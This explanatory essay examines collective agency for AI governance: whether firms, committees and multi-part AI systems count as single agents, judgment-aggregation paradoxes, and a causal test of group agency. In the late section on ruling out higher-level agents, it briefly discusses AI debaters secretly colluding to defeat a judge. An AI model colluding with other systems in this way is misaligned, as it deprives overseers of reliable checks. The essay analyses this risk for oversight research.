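# Collective agency in AI governance: treating firms, states and AI systems as single agents

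## What it takes for a group to count as one agent

To say "the company wants to release its model before its rivals do, so it will cut its safety tests short" is to treat a firm as a single agent, something that has aims and a view of its situation and acts on both. Philosophers discuss this as collective agency. Treating groups as agents is common throughout AI governance. Regulators place duties on companies, governments try to deter other governments, and engineers ask what a set of AI systems working together is trying to do.

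The speaker is making both a forecast and a claim about blame. The company's wish to be first will affect what it does, so anyone who knows of the wish can predict that the company will shorten its tests, and a regulator who makes short tests expensive enough can expect longer ones. If the company wanted the early release and cut the tests to get it, the company is also to blame for the cut, and people whom the model harms have a complaint against the company as well as against the manager who signed the schedule. People often don't distinguish these two claims, though they rest on different facts about the group.

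### Three conditions of agency

Both claims presuppose that the company is an agent at all. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its "beliefs").
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
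- It can act on its environment on the basis of these states, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

List gives the example of a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The definition does not mention a brain or consciousness. List holds that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of circuits.

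A firm meets the conditions fairly easily. Its accounts, sales forecasts and board-adopted risk assessments serve as its beliefs. A purchasing manager who privately doubts the sales forecast still orders stock based on it. Targets and budgets serve as the firm's desires, and it acts when authorised people sign contracts or ship a product. A state's intelligence assessments serve as its beliefs and its declared policies as its desires, and its ministries and armed forces carry out those policies. But a state also has many partly independent offices, so what it "believes" may differ from one ministry to the next.

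The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent. Each has his own errands, but they have no forecast or goal in common, and List points out that treating them as one agent would not explain anything better. A strike is a harder case, because the strikers share a demand, coordinate, and bring about something that none of them could bring about alone. List still locates the agency in the individual workers, since their own aims and their expectations of one another are enough to explain the walkout. The union that called the strike may count as an agent if it has an executive and a negotiating position that persist when particular members change their minds.

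### Aggregates, joint action and group agents

The word "group" covers three different things. An aggregate is a collection of individuals whom an observer happens to describe together. In joint action, several agents act together without forming an additional agent. A group agent is an organised collective that has its own goals and picture of the world, and acts on them.

Joint action differs from an aggregate of individual actions in having a shared aim. Spiegel (2026) illustrates this in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* with examples from the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello. People who run to the same shelter in a storm each want to stay dry, and the crowd under the roof is a by-product. People who hunt an antelope together share a goal, know that they share it, and take different roles in reaching it. On Tomasello's reading, chimpanzees hunting monkeys are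 closer to the crowd in the storm, though they may look like the antelope hunters, because each tries to get the prey for itself, and usually the strongest ends up with the most.

A group agent needs more than joint action, though a company whose staff never cooperated could do nothing. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with List, has since divided what a group agent needs into five elements: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of the individual members, the authorising of a voice for the group, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment (Pettit 2023).

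A group's members do not have to agree for it to count as an agent. List says a company whose directors are fighting over its direction can still be a group agent, as long as an observer cannot explain its overall behaviour without treating it as one. A united group, however, may not be an agent in its own right. In *Redundant Group Agency*, the political theorist Lars Moen (2019) gives the example of a group under a dictator, whose attitudes are simply the dictator's. Similarly, if a founder decides everything, a statement about what the company wants is just a statement about what the founder wants. The interesting groups are those whose procedures can produce a position that most of their members reject.

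### The intentional stance

An outsider rarely sees those procedures. The usual test for agency from outside is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. In Moen's account of the steps, the observer assumes that the thing is rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given those beliefs and desires.

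Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting behavior. From the design stance, one expects a thing to do what its makers built it to do, so pressing the "L" key should put an "L" on the screen. From the physical stance, one reasons from the material and the laws of nature, which is the only way to foresee that the key will fail because somebody has spilled water on the keyboard. Dennett called predicting a chess computer from the physical stance "a pointless and herculean labor". A decent player can predict its moves much better by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett's criterion, which List quotes, is that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. Volcanoes and the solar system do not qualify, because physics predicts them better.

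Taking the stance towards a group means ignoring its members, much as we ignore a colleague's neurons when predicting what the colleague will do. An analyst who has never met an employee of the company in the opening example can assume that the company knows its rival's release date and wants the market, and can predict a hurried launch. On Moen's account, an analyst who looks instead at the individual employees and what each stands to gain is taking the physical stance towards the company.

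### The argument from explanatory indispensability

Prediction of this kind might be no more than a handy trick. List offers an argument that it is more, which runs in outline as follows:

1. Nobody can make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing some property to it, there is provisional reason to think that it really has the property.
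3. So there is provisional reason to think that those collectives really are intentional agents.

List appeals to the social sciences to support the claim that explanation needs group agents. Economists model the firm as a rational actor, and a profit-maximising firm may fit the model better than any human does. Scholars of international relations model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. These examples are good evidence that social scientists use such models but weaker evidence that they need them, since a discipline can keep a model because it is tractable, and List does not report how many of the models' predictions were correct.

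Moen argues against the claim with an imagined political party. The party votes on whether greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, whether it should support emission cuts if they do, and whether it should support the cuts. Every member privately accepts the overwhelming evidence that emissions cause warming. But two-thirds of them do not want the party to support the cuts, so they vote that emissions do not cause warming. The party's official belief is now one that no member holds and that the evidence contradicts. An observer who assumed the party was rational would have predicted the opposite vote, but could have understood the actual one by looking at the members' motives.

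The example is less damaging than it looks. The same two-thirds reject the step from warming to cuts, so honest votes would also have defeated the policy. Voting falsely only protects against some colleagues changing their minds, and Moen has to assume that members would deny a known fact for that protection. An observer could also predict the party's behavior from outside, by ascribing to it a strong dislike of emission cuts and expecting it to deny inconvenient facts, as people do. Moen considers such a person, Linda, who denies warming because she wants to go on consuming as before. He answers that Linda, unlike the party, does not consist of smaller agents with strategies of their own. That is true, but it concerns her internal makeup, which the intentional stance was supposed to work without examining.

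Moen's more modest claim still stands: groups have a source of false belief that individuals lack, so the stance is less reliable with groups. List and Pettit recognise the problem and propose arranging the group so that honest voting serves each member's interests, or bringing members to care more about the reasons for a decision than about its outcome. Moen replies that nobody knows how to do this robustly with real people. The dispute matters to an AI regulator who reads a developer's risk assessment as a statement of what the developer believes. If the staff who wrote it wanted a particular launch date, the assessment may be a poor guide both to the risk and to what anyone at the company thinks.

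A further question is whether the usefulness of group agency in explanations shows that group agents exist. List compares group agency to gravity and electromagnetic fields. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without them, which is reason enough to think them real until a better theory comes along. Spiegel objects that List and Pettit's book shows only that talk of group agents is economical, which is no argument that they exist. She compares this to the physics of gases, where the laws of thermodynamics are far simpler than a statistical account of every particle but reduce entirely to it. She adds that nothing seems to rule out in principle that anthropological research with the help of AI will describe more and more collective behaviour in terms of individuals.

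Spiegel rightly distinguishes convenience from indispensability, and List's argument needs indispensability. But her analogy with temperature supports her case less than she supposes. Physicists generally conclude from the reduction that temperature is nothing over and above the motion of particles, and few conclude that gases have no temperature. A defender of group agents could say something similar about firms and their members. The defender would then have to give up the idea that a group has a further mind independent of what its members do, but List and Pettit already reject that idea. They hold that the members' contributions fix the group's attitudes. In a passage that Spiegel quotes, they call their arguments for the group's autonomy "epistemological" because these depend on how hard it is to derive the group's attitudes from the members'. On that reading, the case for group agents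 is only as strong as the difficulty of doing without them, and it could weaken as observers learn more about the members.

### Realism, interpretivism and individualism

List and Pettit are realists about group agents. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit rejects three ways of explaining them away: that talk of group agency is a metaphor, that the agency belongs to some individual or set of individuals, and that theories of the social world can do without it. For List, successfully interpreting a group as an agent is evidence that it meets the three conditions. This evidence could mislead, because being an agent depends on having the states and the capacity, not on whether observers can interpret the group as one.

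Interpretivists do not require that further fact. In *Interpreting Organizations*, the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen holds that something is an intentional agent if and only if it can be interpreted as one, and argues that organisations meet this condition. According to her book *Groups as Agents*, the interpreter assumes that the group has a rational point of view, from which it can assess whether its attitudes are true and consistent, and ascribes to it the attitudes that a rational agent ought to have. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, Tollefsen (2002) defends the view that certain groups are literally intentional agents.

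Moen's party is a harder case for interpretivists than for realists. If agency is only a matter of being interpretable, a group that outsiders persistently misread is not an agent, whereas a realist can say that it is an agent and outsiders are reading it badly. Interpretivists can partly answer this by looking inside the group. *Explaining Collective Agency* defends an "internalist" version of interpretivism, on which the main evidence for a group's attitudes is what the members involved in its internal processes believe and intend. This version suits anyone with powers of inspection, who can interview staff and read minutes instead of guessing from press releases. But it loses part of the appeal of the intentional stance, which was that observers didn't have to do this work.

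Individualists think that talk of group minds is shorthand for what members do. Their most careful argument concerns language. Ludwig, in *The Ontology of Collective Action*, starts from the sentence "We built a boat", which can mean that each of us built his own boat or that we built one between us. With *x* for a member of the group and *e* for an event of boat-building, the two readings differ in the order of "every" and "there is":

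- **Separately:** for every *x* among us, there is an *e* of which *x* was the only agent.
- **Together:** there is an *e* of which every *x* among us was an agent, and nobody else was.

On both readings individuals fill the agent's place. The group comes in only as a way of saying which individuals.

Institutions look like a counterexample because they outlive their members. In 1954 the US Supreme Court reversed its 1896 ruling on racial segregation, though no justice took part in both decisions. Ludwig answers that "the Supreme Court" is a description that refers to different people at different times, roughly "those who are justices then". One set of people made the first ruling, and another set, holding the same offices, overturned it. He gives a similar account of companies in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), where a corporate office is a role whose function people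 collectively accept, and whoever holds the office carries out that function partly through her own intentional acts.

This removes one reason for believing in group agents, which is that our sentences about groups would be false without them. It doesn't affect List's main reason, which is that explanation requires group agents. A sentence can be true of individuals even if the best explanation of their pattern of behavior still refers to the institution. But if individuals are the only agents, as Ludwig holds, they must bear all the responsibility for what a group does. He adds that blame can be distributed over people without being divided among them, so each person's share need not be smaller in a larger group.

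Defenders of group agency often appeal to the practice of blaming organisations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* considers the view that "the Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low" is a useful falsehood. It replies that holding organisations responsible, as in lawsuits against tobacco companies, seems to presuppose that they literally have mental states such as beliefs. Spiegel responds with the example of the penalty of about five billion dollars that the US consumer-protection authority imposed on Facebook for privacy violations. The penalty shows what the legal practice is, and perhaps that it is useful when nobody can identify the individual wrongdoers, but it does not show that Facebook has a mind. Spiegel seems right on this point, because a practice can serve its purpose even if it presupposes something false.

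### Why prediction and responsibility need different things

Predicting a company's conduct does not require settling much of this dispute. A regulator who wants to know whether a fine will lengthen safety tests needs the company to respond consistently to changes in costs and information, in the way its supposed goals imply. Ludwig can accept such a pattern and treat talk of the company's goals as shorthand. The pattern must also hold under the conditions the regulator plans to create, which requires testing.

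List insists that meeting his three conditions is not enough to make something a moral agent. An agent can be fairly blamed only if it can also judge what it has reason to do, including what it owes to others, and act on that judgment. The chess computer passes the test of prediction because it tracks the position, pursues the win and responds to threats so dependably that an opponent can plan around it. But it cannot consider whether it ought to win, for instance against a child who is about to cry, and nobody thinks it wrongs the child by winning.

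A group can also be answerable for its decisions without being predictable. Suppose a newly elected city council has no settled majority, but it hears objections, debates them, publishes its reasons and sometimes reverses itself when a resident shows that it was wrong. Residents can fairly demand that the council justify last month's vote, even though they could not have predicted it and cannot predict the next one. Even Moen, who thinks that ascribing agency to groups is a poor way to predict them, does not deny that people may be right to hold certain groups responsible for what they do.

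## How a group can reach a view that most of its members reject

A committee can reach a decision that most of its members oppose even if all of them vote honestly and follow the rules. Suppose an AI developer leaves the launch of its models to a release committee of three. The committee's charter says that a model goes out if, and only if, the safety tests are reliable and the safeguards work. For the latest model, the members judge as follows:

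| | Are the tests reliable? | Do the safeguards work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three members reason soundly. A accepts both conditions and favours release. B doubts the safeguards and C doubts the tests, so both oppose release. The committee accepts each condition by two votes to one, but by the same margin it rejects the release that follows from them under its charter. This can happen because only A belongs to both majorities.

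Most judges on a panel may think that there was a valid contract, and most may think that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while most also think that he is not liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described how this can happen in courts. Philosophers call the problem the discursive dilemma. It arises in judgment aggregation, the task of combining members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions.

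List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives a more extreme version with three questions: whether the defendant did the act, whether the contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. Each of three judges answers no to a different question, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But each question gets two yes votes, so if the court derives its verdict from those votes, it finds the defendant liable.

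### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can, given some conditions that look modest. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The first three conditions concern how the rule treats the members' judgments:

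- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap their judgments with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

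The other three say what it takes for the group's judgments to be rational. The theorem assumes that each member already meets them.

- **Completeness:** for every proposition at issue, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- **Consistency:** the group never accepts both.
- **Deductive closure:** the group accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts, if that is also at issue.

Majority voting in a committee of three meets every condition except the last. The committee accepts that the tests are reliable and that the safeguards work, but it does not accept the conclusion that follows, "release". If it adds that conclusion, it accepts both "release" and "don't release", and so violates consistency instead.

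The proof that every other rule fails too can use the same committee. "The tests are reliable", "the safeguards work" and "don't release" each have two supporters. Under anonymity, a rule can only count supporters, and under systematicity, it must treat equal counts alike. So the committee has to accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "don't release", so completeness requires it to accept "release". But release implies that the tests are reliable, which the committee has not accepted.

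This reasoning does not depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds rules, unanimity, and a rule under which the minority wins. List and Pettit extend it to larger odd-numbered committees by adding members in pairs, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything, which keeps the three counts equal. For even-numbered committees, they consider a case where exactly half the members favour release. Equal treatment then forces the committee to accept both "release" and "don't release", or neither.

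List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the most contestable condition. The release committee has good reason to reject it. Its charter presents release as a consequence of the other two answers, so it seems odd to insist that the committee decide all three questions by the same procedure.

### Ways out of the dilemma

A group that holds coherent views must therefore give up at least one of the conditions. The next table shows the release committee's results under several procedures, with the members' opinions held fixed.

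| Procedure | Tests reliable? | Safeguards work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on the conclusion | open | open | no |
| Fixed order: release, tests, safeguards | yes | no | no |
| Fixed order: release, safeguards, tests | no | yes | no |
| Require unanimity | open | open | open |

Under **premise voting**, the committee votes on the tests and the safeguards and derives its decision on release from the results. It releases the model, although B and C both think it should not. The committee gives up systematicity, because it never counts the members' judgments on release. The procedure works only if the members agree on which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that they may not. C might start from the judgment that releasing this model would plainly be reckless, and conclude that something must be wrong with the tests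 or the safeguards.

Under **conclusion voting**, the committee votes only on release, and the model is not released. The committee then has no reason to give for its decision. Engineers who ask what to fix will learn that most members think the tests are fine and most think the safeguards are fine. Moen considers this a serious defect in a supposed agent, which should be able to give reasons for its decisions. *Bratman on institutional agency* makes a similar objection to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who defends the reality of institutional agency on modest foundations. It argues that those foundations cannot plausibly account for the reasons on which institutions believe and act, which people need in order to evaluate what institutions do.

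The committee could instead take all three questions in a **fixed order**, voting on each one unless its earlier answers already settle it. Suppose it votes against release first and then votes that the tests are reliable. It must then conclude that the safeguards don't work, since reliable tests and working safeguards would require release. With this committee, whichever question comes last gets an answer that the majority rejects. Two of the six possible orders put release last and so lead to release, which means a chair who wants the model released can get that result by setting the agenda.

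Sometimes nobody chooses the order in which a group settles related questions. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. It must either accept what its earlier promises imply or retract one of them. Similarly, a developer that certifies its tests in spring and its safeguards in summer may find that it has more or less decided on an autumn launch.

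Leaving questions open gives up completeness. The committee might accept only what all its members accept, which in this case is nothing. List and Pettit report a less demanding threshold: with *k* questions, a group stays consistent if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then dissent from any one accepted proposition. Even if each question has different dissenters, together they are fewer than the whole group, so at least one member accepts everything the group accepts. That member's views are consistent, so the group's are too. With three questions, the release committee would need more than two-thirds of its three members, which again means all of them. Whether the company releases the model would then depend on what it does when the committee has no view.

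Finally, the members can **revise their votes after a trial vote**. According to Moen, Pettit especially favours this procedure. The members see that their trial vote was yes, yes and no, discuss it, and change their votes until the result is consistent. The committee releases the model if B defers to the other two about the safeguards, but not if A comes to share C's doubts about the tests. The original table doesn't show who will change their vote.

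Discussion may also bring the members' opinions close enough together for ordinary majority voting to work. List and Pettit describe one pattern that guarantees this in a group with an odd number of members. The members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The release committee cannot be lined up this way. C is alone on the tests, B on the safeguards and A on release, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, where there is room for only two.

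List and Pettit also consider giving one person authority over the result, which means giving up anonymity, the requirement that all members' views count equally. They think many companies do something like this, since the directors can step in when the members' combined views are inconsistent.

### Misreporting a premise

Everyone has voted honestly so far, but under premise voting B has a reason not to, as the members of Moen's party did. B thinks the safeguards are broken and can see that the committee is about to release the model anyway. If B falsely reports that the tests are unreliable, the committee finds them unreliable by two votes to one and the release fails. C could also block the release by falsely reporting that the safeguards are broken. Neither needs to know how the others will vote, because voting no on a premise can never make release more likely.

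Whether B will lie depends on what B cares about. Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, show that premise voting is safe from such tactics only if the members are "reason-oriented", meaning they care about the committee getting the premises right. If the members are "outcome-oriented" and care only about the decision, premise voting and conclusion voting produce the same judgments in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their vote. If B and C are outcome-oriented, the release committee will block the model under either procedure.

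Conclusion voting is less open to manipulation, because B can vote directly against release, but the committee then decides without giving reasons. On List and Pettit's analysis, as Moen reports it, a voting rule is safe from manipulation when the group decides each proposition independently of the others and extra support for a proposition can never cause the group to reject it. Premise voting fails the first condition because it derives the decision on release from the votes on the premises, which keeps the group consistent but gives B a reason to lie about a premise.

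The committee's minutes also record the lie, so an auditor who relies on them may order the company to repair tests that work and never hear about the doubtful safeguards.

### The decision procedure as part of the company

Real companies rarely decide by a vote among equals. The philosopher Peter French, whose work List treats as a classic on corporate responsibility, argued that each company has a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of a chart of the company's positions and levels of authority, and a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. When a manager signs a launch order in the way the structure prescribes, French would say that the company has launched the product, and for its own reasons, whatever the manager's private reasons were.

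The release committee shows why French was right to give structure so much weight. If the charter changes from premise voting to conclusion voting, the company's decision changes even though nobody has changed their mind. In a 1970 article that List quotes, the philosopher Virginia Held made a related argument that a list of members does not adequately represent an organised group, because a description of the group must include "the decision method by which the members act as a group". One weakness of French's account is that a company's chart may not match how it actually makes decisions. If the committee's charter prescribes premise voting but the chief executive decides privately, the charter is a poor guide to what the company will do.

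A company may also divide the questions among different people. Moen discusses a case in which each of two expert subgroups has the final say on one premise. Each accepts the premise in its own field and both reject the conclusion, but the group accepts the conclusion anyway. This does not look rare for companies, although Moen calls it "a very special case" and supposes that defenders of group agency might dismiss it as rare. If the testing team certifies the tests, the security team certifies the safeguards and each privately doubts the other's work, the company will release a model that both teams would have held back.

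In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot in general be a function of the members' judgments on that proposition alone. It depends on their whole sets of judgments. In the 2010 version, they call this dependence "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise".

To see the difference, suppose that C on the release committee comes to agree with B on everything, and so now trusts the tests but doubts the safeguards. A still favours releasing the model, and B and C still oppose it. But the safeguards now fail by two votes to one, so under premise voting the committee decides against release, whereas before C's change of mind it decided in favour.

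Group agency may not need even setwise dependence. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* proposes a looser relation, in which it is probably enough for the group's rationality and its members' habits of behaviour to keep influencing each other. The trial vote seems to work this way. Its result changes some members' opinions, so the opinions they held beforehand don't fix the committee's final view.

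### Does the group have a mind of its own?

List and Pettit take the result to support the view that group agents are more than the sum of their members. It does refute one simple form of individualism, which the philosopher Anthony Quinton stated in a passage that List quotes. Quinton claimed that ascribing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to its members, so that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. The release committee is a counterexample because, under premise voting, it favours release while most of its members oppose it.

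A more careful individualist will say that the committee's decision follows from the members' judgments and the procedure, and that people supplied both. List and Pettit observe that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition often depends on the members' attitudes to others. They infer that facts about the group are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that one cannot predict the group from its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes the logical side of the individualist's objection, calling this inference invalid.

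The objection seems correct. Anyone who has the first table and knows that the committee votes on premises can work out in a few seconds that it will release the model. The members' judgments and the rule fully explain the decision. Defenders of group agency can reply that real organisations answer thousands of connected questions over many years, and that nobody could work out their decisions in this way. That may be true, but it would be true of any complicated system, and it has little to do with majorities that contradict each other.

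The individualist may add that the members chose the procedure, so the result is theirs even if they dislike it. This is less convincing, because members often inherit their procedures from people who left long ago and may be unable to change them when it matters. If the release committee could pick a new rule on the day of the vote, B and C would switch to conclusion voting and stop the release. The committee holds a position against its majority only because its charter is hard to change. But the individualist does not need the claim about choice. People wrote the charter and people keep following it, which is enough to show that no further mind is involved.

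List also replies that a group's actions can depend on its members without being the members' actions. A person's actions depend on the cerebellum and the muscles, but nobody thinks the cerebellum performed them. The comparison helps someone who already accepts that the committee is an agent, but it cannot show that the committee is one, because an individualist will deny that a committee relates to its members as a person relates to a cerebellum. List's case for group agents must still rest on the claim that they are indispensable to explanation, and the discursive dilemma adds less to that case than its prominence in the literature suggests.

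### What a forecaster has to know

The dilemma matters more for prediction. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the committee will release the model, and learns that two of the three members oppose release. Under premise voting with honest members, a forecast based on that count is wrong. The regulator would have done better to ask what members think about the tests and the safeguards, and which rule the committee uses. If the committee takes its questions in a fixed order, the regulator should also ask what the order is and who sets the agenda.

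The regulator also has to judge whether the members care more about the reasons or the outcome. If they care only about the outcome, Dietrich and List's result implies that the simple count is a good guide after all, because B and C will vote against the premises. The choice between premise voting and conclusion voting affects the forecast most when the members vote honestly.

With honest members and premise voting, an outsider may be able to predict what the committee will do without knowing the members' opinions. For example, a competitor might know the charter and read in the committee's published findings that the tests are reliable and the safeguards work. The competitor could then correctly predict a launch by treating the committee as a single agent that acts on its beliefs. Under conclusion voting, the committee would have no findings to publish, so the competitor would have to ask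 the members.

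## Testing whether a group can be predicted as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that starts from a detailed model of the group, including every member, and replaces the members with one rational agent. The group counts as a collective agent if this simpler model predicts what the group does, both in its current circumstances and after somebody changes them. The test requires both because a competitor who has read a committee's charter and findings may correctly forecast its next launch without knowing what the committee would do if a regulator doubled the fine for unsafe releases.

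The hardest requirement is predicting how the group will respond to changes. Suppose a company has released a model every March for five years. We could expect a sixth March release because the company always releases then, or because it wants to catch the spring market. These explanations lead to different predictions only if the market moves to autumn, when a company with that goal would move its release too. A regulator also changes a company's circumstances by imposing a fine or a reporting duty, so the company's past behaviour may be a poor guide to its response.

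### Policies and goals in a causal game

The test uses causal games, which are diagrams of agents' decisions, chance events and utilities (scores for how well each agent has done), with arrows running from causes to effects. Jørgensen and colleagues also give each of these variables a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

Their definition of agency concerns policies. Suppose a developer follows the rule "release within a month of any rival". Its releases depend on its rivals' releases, but a simple script could follow the same rule. The developer is an agent if it would replace the rule once it stopped serving the developer's goal, for instance after a regulator made hurried releases expensive. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues similarly treat agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if trying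 to steer the world in a particular direction.

A rationality relation lists the policies that an agent with a given utility could adopt in each context. The context consists of all the other mechanisms, including other agents' policies. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use the best-response relation. On this relation, a policy *s* is rational in context *c* if no available policy *s*′ has a higher expected utility:

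E[*U* | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *s*′, *c*] for every *s*′

A variable is an agent, relative to a utility and a rationality relation, if its policy is rational in every context.

This definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the developer's utility is 5 whatever happens. Every policy is then a best response, so anything the developer does is consistent with its goal, and the same would be true of a stone with constant utility. Ascribing a constant goal rules out no behavior, so it yields no forecasts that could turn out to be false.

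Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its response to the same inputs would differ between at least two contexts. This excludes the stone and the script, but not a developer that arbitrarily rewrites its release policy whenever the tax code changes, since that developer still counts as an agent with a constant goal. The ascribed goal also has to rule out some policies to be useful for forecasting.

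### The abstraction condition

The next step is to compare the detailed model with the simple one. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple model gives the same answers as a detailed one, including about what happens when something changes. The modeller first decides which detailed variables correspond to which simple ones. A mapping τ then translates outcomes from the detailed model into the simple one, and a mapping ω does the same for interventions. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

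τ(Detailed(*y*)) = Simple(ω(*y*)) for every intervention *y* that ω covers

On the left, the modeller intervenes in the detailed model, lets the agents settle into an equilibrium and summarises the result. On the right, the modeller summarises the intervention, applies it to the simple model and lets the single agent respond. Both routes must give the same result. "No intervention" counts as a case, so the simple model must also match ordinary behaviour. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the simple model also corresponds to a possible intervention on the detailed one.

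Even agents with identical goals can fail this test. Suppose two teams each choose between an old and a new file format. Each team gets a payoff of 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and 0 if they choose differently. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent choosing for both teams would always pick the new format. The detailed model of two separate teams therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple model of one agent has only one.

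If each team instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose the new format, and the single-agent model now fits. Jørgensen and colleagues call this reasoning first-mover rationality. So whether the two teams form a collective agent depends on how each expects the other to react, even though their goal is the same in both cases.

### A system that seeks a reward neither part seeks

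Conversely, parts with different goals can together form an agent with a third goal. One example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts the reward it will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction, so neither part's utility is the reward itself.

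Suppose such a system steers a robot that can turn left or right. Turning left takes it to the workshop 80% of the time, and turning right takes it there 30% of the time. The robot has a 90% chance of a reward in the workshop and a 20% chance elsewhere. An accurate critic predicts:

- **Left:** 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- **Right:** 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The actor turns left. If an engineer swaps the two chances of reward, the predictions become 0.34 for left and 0.69 for right, and the actor turns right. An observer who didn't know about the critic and modelled the robot as one agent seeking reward would have predicted both turns.

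Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for any such probabilities, the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part system, and its agent is a best responder whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested this model in *Discovering agents* (2023) but gave no argument for it. The proof also resolves a puzzle about incentives. A standard way of reading incentives off the diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the robot's location, though the whole system steers towards the workshop. In the single-agent model, the agent does have this incentive.

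The proof assumes that the critic is accurate about both actions. The critic's utility doesn't reward accuracy about an action the actor never takes, so a real critic could keep underrating turning right, and the robot would miss the better reward. The single-agent model also leaves out the critic. If someone tampers with the critic so that it overrates turning right, the robot will turn right, but the model can't represent the tampering. Similarly, treating a company as one agent may predict how it responds to a fine but not what it does after someone misleads its accountants.

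### Ruling out a higher-level agent

An overseer may want assurance that a set of systems does not form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. Suppose the simple model is a strong abstraction, and two further conditions hold:

- Each part of the group follows a fixed policy, whatever the other mechanisms are.
- The simple model keeps every distinction in the inputs on which the group acts.

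If the parts' policies are fixed, the group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model. A non-trivial agent would respond differently to some input depending on the context. With fixed policies, the group responds to any given input in the same way in every context, and so does the supposed agent in the simple model, because that model preserves the inputs and has to match the detailed one.

The condition about inputs matters because describing them crudely can make a fixed rule look like a changing policy. Suppose an office always approves small requests and refuses large ones, but the simple model records only that a request arrived. If applicants start making larger requests, the office will seem to have become stricter.

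Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could support safety by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate gives no assurance if the debaters secretly work together. But the theorem applies only to fixed policies, and useful debaters adapt to each other and to the judge. It also doesn't apply to companies whose staff respond to incentives. It mainly gives assurance about groups of simple scripts, which few people worry about, and Jørgensen and colleagues call for a more complete theory.

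To apply the theorem to a language model, the modeller must also choose what counts as a change of policy. A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, but it may act differently after reading about a new penalty in its instructions. The policy has stayed the same if the modeller treats the instructions as an input to it. But if the modeller treats the penalty as part of the context, the policy has changed, and the theorem gives no assurance.

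### Predicting a rival's response by hand

Jørgensen and colleagues' largest example concerns countries that choose how much to pollute. Each country benefits from its own pollution *q*, with diminishing returns, and suffers from the world total *Q*. Its utility is:

*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²

*A* measures the benefit of polluting, *B* how fast the benefit diminishes, and *D* the harm from the total. At the country's best response, a little more pollution brings no further gain, so *A* − 2*Bq* − 2*DQ* = 0. Rearranging gives:

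*q* = ½(*A*/*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

Adding up this equation over all countries gives the total:

*Q* = ½ × (sum of all *A*/*B*) ÷ (1 + sum of all *D*/*B*)

If two countries each have *A*/*B* = 8 and *D*/*B* = 0.5, the total is ½ × 16 ÷ 2 = 4, and each country emits 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. If a tax lowers the first country's *A*/*B* to 6, the total falls to ½ × 14 ÷ 2 = 3.5. The first country then emits 3 − 1.75 = 1.25, and the second emits 4 − 1.75 = 2.25.

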